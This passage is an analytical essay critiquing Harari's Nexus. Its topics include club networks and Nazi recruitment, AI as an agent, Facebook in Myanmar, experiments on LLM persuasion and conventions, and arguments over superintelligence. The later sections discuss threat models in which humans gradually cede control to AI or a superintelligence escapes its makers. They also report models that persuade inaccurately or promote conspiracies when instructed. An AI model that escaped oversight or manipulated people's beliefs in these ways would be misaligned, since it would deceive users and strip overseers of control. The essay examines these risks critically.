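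Evidence from German clubs also supports the network explanation. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) found that people joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more clubs relative to their population, whereas many earlier writers had thought that fascism appealed to lonely people whose social ties had dissolved. The researchers used old city directories to count 22,127 clubs and associations in 229 German towns and cities in the 1920s. They left out political and religious organisations, and almost half of the groups they counted were ones such as choirs, sports clubs and animal breeders' societies. They then used a sample of Nazi membership cards to estimate how quickly people in each place had joined the party between 1925 and January 1933.

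People joined the party faster in towns with more clubs per head. A one-standard-deviation increase in club density was associated with at least 15% faster entry, after controlling for town size and the shares of Catholics and workers. In towns with club density above the median, about 35 people per 1,000 joined, compared with about 28 in the others.

Towns with many clubs might have been more nationalistic to begin with. Satyanath and colleagues reply that the differences in club life go back to the mid-nineteenth century. Where records survive, the towns whose associations sent delegates to left-wing democratic congresses in 1848 tended to have more clubs in the 1920s. Those associations supported universal human rights, so the towns' club life is unlikely to have grown out of views like the Nazis'. This makes earlier nationalism, the most worrying alternative explanation, less plausible,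 but it doesn't rule out every other one.

Individual stories suggest how the clubs helped. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the Nazi Party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to recruit many others. Another member recalled thinking of the Nazis as "a group of criminals" until he learned that a calm, quiet colleague he respected was one of their local leaders.

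These clubs are the kind of human-to-human chain that Harari thinks large networks outgrew with the help of stories. The Nazis had a story for millions of strangers, but it was more persuasive when it came from a friend at the gymnastics club. The gymnasts didn't need a mass delusion to hold their club together. It was an honest, useful network, and it helped to spread a terrible message because its members trusted one another. The study therefore supports Harari's claim that "our problem" is a network problem better than his further claim that it is an information problem.

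That trust may be as universal as any human trait, and it is usually welcome. It didn't always help the Nazis, though. In the German states with more stable governments, Satyanath and colleagues found no link between the density of clubs and how quickly people joined the party. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between towns, because there were only a few states and they differed in other ways too. But it is what we would expect if Harari's reply to his critics is right, since similarly sociable people were apparently safer under better institutions.

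But the clubs explain only part of the party's growth. Towns with more clubs gained 7 or 8 more new members per 1,000 inhabitants than towns with fewer clubs, which still gained about 28. The slump, the party's propaganda and ordinary human credulity were present in all of these towns, so comparing the towns can't show how much each factor contributed to the 28.

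## Why AI is said to make the danger greater

In the cases so far, people decided what a network did with its information. A pigeon could carry Whittlesey's note but couldn't rewrite it, and a printing press couldn't decide whom the magistrates tried. Harari thinks AI is different, calling it "an agent" rather than "a tool" because it can make decisions and create ideas by itself.

### From tool to agent

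In the prologue, Harari contrasts AI with knives and bombs, which don't choose whom to kill, and with gramophones, which play symphonies but can't compose them. In a July 2026 interview with El País, he said that an AI weapon could decide which building to hit and might invent a weapon nobody had thought of. As an example of machine invention, he cited AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which beat a human champion in 2016 by finding a new way to play.

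In the prologue, Harari expected AI to become able to create new life-forms "in the next few decades", perhaps by writing genetic code. That forecast now looks too cautious. Only a year after the hardback came out, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported in *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* (2025) that they had made 16 working viruses from genomes written by an AI model. The viruses infect only bacteria, though, and biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive.

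The line between tools and agents is less sharp than Harari makes it. A landmine "decides" whom to kill in a very weak sense, since it goes off under whoever steps on it. But its makers know exactly what will set it off, whereas AlphaGo's designers couldn't have predicted its moves. Harari's argument depends less on whether a machine really decides than on whether people can foresee what it will do and stop it in time.

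Harari counts AI as a new member of the network because it is an agent that can act on messages as well as carry them. In chapter 6 of *Nexus*, he imagines one computer posting a false story and another blocking it. A third infers that a political crisis is starting and sells risky stocks to buy safer government bonds. All this happens before any human can notice and work out what the computers are doing. He took the idea further at Davos in January 2026, where, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons with rights and obligations. Companies are already legal persons, which makes them fictions in Harari's sense, but people have always had to make a company's decisions for it, whereas an AI might make its own.

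Harari also writes that computers already decide whether to give people mortgages, hire them or send them to prison. The claim about prison is an exaggeration. Later in the book he discusses Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in 2013. The judge consulted COMPAS, a program that had rated Loomis likely to reoffend, but still made the decision. Loomis couldn't find out how the program had reached its rating, but only because its maker treated the method as a trade secret.

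### The Silicon Curtain

Harari thinks the Hollywood picture of "rebellious robots running in the streets" is unlikely, and says it distracts people from the real dangers. He describes two, and calls both the Silicon Curtain, after the Iron Curtain of the Cold War, with chips and code in place of barbed wire.

The Silicon Curtain might divide rival human powers. An AI arms race would give them ever more destructive weapons, and a small incident could start a catastrophic war. This danger doesn't depend on AI being an agent, because the arms race described earlier works the same way with AI as with missiles. But faster weapons would leave governments less time to check whether an alarm was false.

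The curtain might also separate all humans from AI. People would live inside "a web of unfathomable algorithms" that managed their lives and reshaped their politics, and they could not stop it. Such a totalitarian system might have no human dictator, so Harari thinks that people who worry mainly about China, Russia or a "post-democratic United States" misunderstand the threat. As Robinson puts it, "You can't send an AI to the gulag." Robinson adds that democracies are harder for an AI to control completely, because they spread information and decisions more widely.

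Harari's clearest account of how this might happen comes from an August 2026 interview with The Economist, which the Russian site ИноСМИ translated as *ИИ нас победит* (2026). He begins with money, which he describes as a way for strangers to trust one another. In his account, few people understand the bond market even now, but AI can easily handle the mathematics, so people will let it make more of their financial decisions. It will then devise instruments far more complicated than stocks and bonds, until no human understands the system. If the market crashes, nobody will be able to tell the president why. Harari compares people in this position to cows, whose lives depend on financial arrangements they can't comprehend.

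In this account, people hand over control one convenient step at a time, without any rebellion by AI. This is presumably what Harari had in mind in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema. He told The Economist that trust was already moving from people to machines. People who distrust bankers trust the algorithms behind cryptocurrencies, and people who distrust editors get their news from a feed that an algorithm has arranged.

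Something similar has happened on a small scale. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, largely through automated trading, and then recovered most of their losses. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and economists kept arguing about it for years. But the regulators also introduced automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too fast. The pauses work because humans can still switch the trading off, and they made the market safer without anyone having to understand every trade. That should give Harari some hope for his self-correcting mechanisms.

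ИноСМИ's introduction to this interview reports Harari as saying that humanity could lose control of AI as early as 2028. But El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him as saying only that "some critical thresholds" might have been crossed by then. In the interview itself, he speaks of AI taking over in ten years if development keeps accelerating, and he denies that this is inevitable.

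### Myanmar, 2016–17

Harari's main historical example of algorithms causing harm comes from Myanmar, before today's chatbots existed. In 2016 and 2017, the country's army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, after a small Rohingya armed group raided police and army posts. Soldiers and Buddhist mobs killed thousands of civilians and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. Before and during the violence, false and hateful stories about the Rohingya spread widely on Facebook.

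People wrote those stories, but Harari points out that others in Myanmar were posting cooking lessons and sermons on compassion, and that Facebook's algorithms chose which posts to promote. The company had set the algorithms to maximise "engagement", roughly the time and attention that users gave the site. They found by trial and error that outrage increased it, though nobody at Facebook had asked for a hate campaign. Harari therefore compares the algorithms to newspaper editors rather than to printing presses.

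In The Spectator, James Ball objects that Harari relies too heavily on this one case and builds whole dystopias "from the flimsiest of foundations". The case is weaker than it first appears. The 2018 report of the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar called the role of social media significant, but described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", which sounds more like a tool than an agent. Much of the hatred was also organised. Paul Mozur (2018), in *A Genocide Incited on Facebook, With Posts From Myanmar's Military*, reported that as many as 700 people had worked on the army's secret propaganda operation on the site.

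The army had also driven out about 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, long before Facebook existed. We can't know how many more people would have survived in 2017 if Facebook's feed had worked differently. But Harari is right on the narrower point that a program pursued a harmless-sounding target in a way its owners hadn't intended, and that people in Myanmar couldn't correct it.

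### Experiments with AI groups and AI persuasion

Experiments since then give better evidence about AI as a member of a network. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether groups of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could develop conventions without anyone in charge. They repeatedly paired models at random from groups of 24 or more and asked each to pick a "name", such as a letter of the alphabet, from a shared list. Both models gained points if their names matched and lost points otherwise. Each could remember only its own recent rounds, and the researchers didn't tell it that it belonged to a group.

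The groups nevertheless settled on a single name. They also favoured some names over others, even where models that hadn't yet played showed no such preference. The bias came from the interaction, so testing one model at a time would have missed it. A small set of models that stuck to a different name could also get the whole group to adopt it, if that set was large enough.

The experiment closely parallels Harari's claim about humans, since the fault, if it is one, appears only in the network. It gives developers a good reason to test AIs in groups. But agreeing on a letter is a convention, not a false belief, so the experiment isn't evidence that groups of AIs drift towards delusion.

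*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), reports three experiments in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part. The researchers measured how far people's views moved and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models had made.

Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring the message to the individual, which many people had feared most. The most effective approach was packing the conversation with facts and evidence, or what looked like them. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate.

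The last result helps Harari's case, because a party or company that trains its AI to win arguments may make it less truthful without instructing it to lie. But the models persuaded people with dense, detailed arguments, which fits less well with his view that simple, flattering fictions have the advantage. People apparently cared about evidence, even if they couldn't tell when it was wrong. The study also measured opinions after conversations that the researchers had arranged. Outside an experiment, many people would end the conversation early, and others would hear the opposite case from someone else.

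Other research shows AI correcting false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A version of GPT-4 then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect hadn't faded two months later. People who were supposedly beyond the reach of facts became less convinced when they were given relevant ones. This is awkward for Harari, because it is close to what the naive view of information would predict.

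Costello and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026) that a chatbot can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. More than 2,700 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version gave similar results. Participants rated the model more highly when it promoted conspiracies than when it argued against them. But when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting them, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

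So truth had an advantage, but only after someone imposed a rule favouring it. This supports Harari's remedy better than his gloomier remarks about AI. The same model spread or reduced false beliefs depending on its instructions, and people can still write those instructions and check whether a company follows them.

### Superintelligence and the network thesis

Since publishing *Nexus*, Harari has focused more on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In the afterword to the 2025 paperback, he argues it is strange that the people developing superintelligence say they must hurry because they can't trust their human rivals to slow down, yet expect to be able to trust the superintelligence itself. People have thousands of years' experience of judging one another's promises, but they have never had to judge a superintelligence's.

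A developer that trusts its own AI more than its rivals isn't quite contradicting itself, because it can inspect and retrain the AI but not a rival company. It might also distrust its own system and still prefer it to a competitor's. Neither explanation is reassuring unless the inspection works, and a company in a hurry has less time to inspect. The afterword's argument fits the network thesis well, because even sensible, well-meaning developers can become reckless when they distrust one another.

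Harari made a much simpler argument in a conversation with the journalist Maria Ressa in London on 5 October 2026. "There is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one," he said, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He added that chickens don't control humans, and that the gap between humans and AI will probably be at least as big as the one between chickens and humans.

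Less intelligent organisms can in fact control more intelligent ones. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* has no brain, yet it makes an infected ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws to a leaf, where the fungus can spread its spores. That is little comfort, since such parasites evolved this ability over a very long time and humans would have to control something new that might be changing quickly. A better reply is that chickens didn't design humans, whereas people choose how to train AI, what to connect it to and whether to build it. No species has ever built something more intelligent than itself, so the lack of examples tells us less than it seems to.

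The argument is also hard to reconcile with Harari's claim that human power comes from cooperation. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, yet he says *Homo sapiens* outdid them by cooperating in greater numbers. If he is right, being more intelligent doesn't guarantee power over others. Parliaments give orders to physicists, and company directors manage engineers who would score much higher than them on an intelligence test. Whether humans could control AI would then depend on who cooperates better as well as who is more intelligent.

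AIs can exchange messages far faster than people can, and developers can run thousands of copies of the same model. Ashery and colleagues found that even simple groups of AIs could coordinate without a leader. Harari could make his warning stronger, and more his own, by saying that AI may become better than humans at coordinating, the ability that made humans powerful.

As he put it in London, however, the warning doesn't need the network thesis. Even if every human institution were honest and quick to correct its mistakes, a much more intelligent AI might still escape its makers' control, assuming that intelligence decides who has control. A network could also do harm without superintelligence, by using quite ordinary AI to flood people with persuasive falsehoods or to run markets that nobody understands. The two dangers need different remedies, since a limit on superintelligence wouldn't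 have changed what Facebook promoted in Myanmar, and a better news feed wouldn't make a superintelligence controllable.

The network thesis still helps explain why people might build something so dangerous. In the Economist interview, Harari complained that Elon Musk and other AI leaders call the outcome inevitable, as though Musk, the richest man in the world, could do nothing about it. Harari considers this story irresponsible. It may also be self-fulfilling, because a company that believes its rivals will never stop has less reason to stop.

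Harari opposes the race to superintelligence, which he called "ideological, almost religious", but he doesn't want to halt all AI. When Ressa asked whether development should stop or pause, he said that this was "obviously not what we advocate", and that people could use existing systems in medicine and transport.

### Capitalism and the optimists

The Observer's reviewer complained that capitalism is almost absent from *Nexus*. This matters most in the chapters on AI, because a few very large companies make many of the decisions about AI. Facebook's algorithms promoted outrage because it held attention, which brought in advertising money. Loomis couldn't examine the program that had rated him because a company was protecting its product. A reader could explain both cases quite well without a general theory of information.

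Harari does discuss Facebook's business model, and he has since become blunter about technology companies. *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia* (Abe, 2026), an interview, quotes him in its headline as saying that compassion, empathy and democracy are irrelevant to big tech. Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), apparently the same interview in Slovene, presents him as explaining why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. He still talks to those companies. In November 2026, The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), published on a Microsoft site, featured him and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, discussing whether vastly greater intelligence would help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend.

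The better defence of the book is that profit can't be the whole explanation. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. Governments competing for military advantage could race towards superintelligence even if nobody made money from it. Still, profit determines many of the goals given to today's AI systems, and a remedy that doesn't address it will probably miss much of the problem. Independent auditors are little use if a company can keep its methods secret.

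The optimists reject the warning. Harari quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who writes in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI can improve "everything we care about". Harari also quotes Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to help overcome disease, poverty and environmental damage, and regards developing it as a moral duty. Harari cites these same problems as evidence of human folly, so if the optimists are right, stopping AI would be self-destructive.

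Andreessen also denies that AI is an agent in any worrying sense. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no evolved drive to survive or compete. But a machine can do harm without such a drive or any malice. Facebook's algorithms optimized for the target they were given, and the company was slow to intervene. The dispute is about whether people will keep control of much more capable systems, and Andreessen can't settle that by saying that people control AI now.

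Andreessen's essay even supports Harari's case about rival powers. Andreessen thinks the greatest danger is that China will dominate AI globally before the West does, and he wants the West to develop AI as fast as it can. A Chinese official could reason the same way about America. Both sides would then be racing towards the Silicon Curtain for reasons they consider defensive.

Kurzweil is harder to answer, because he takes the dangers seriously and thinks people can manage them. He can point to the fall in child mortality, which Harari accepts as a triumph of gathering information. If a more capable AI could cure cancers that existing systems can't, refusing to build it would let people die, and Harari has to count those deaths against his policy. Harari may be right that the risk of losing control outweighs them, but showing this requires estimating both, which the comparison with chickens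 doesn't do.

His advice to use "existing AIs" also leaves the limit unclear. A company that followed it in 2024 would never have built the systems that existed in October 2026. To be useful to a regulator, the rule would have to name something developers can test, such as an ability they must not give an AI until they can show they could still shut it down.
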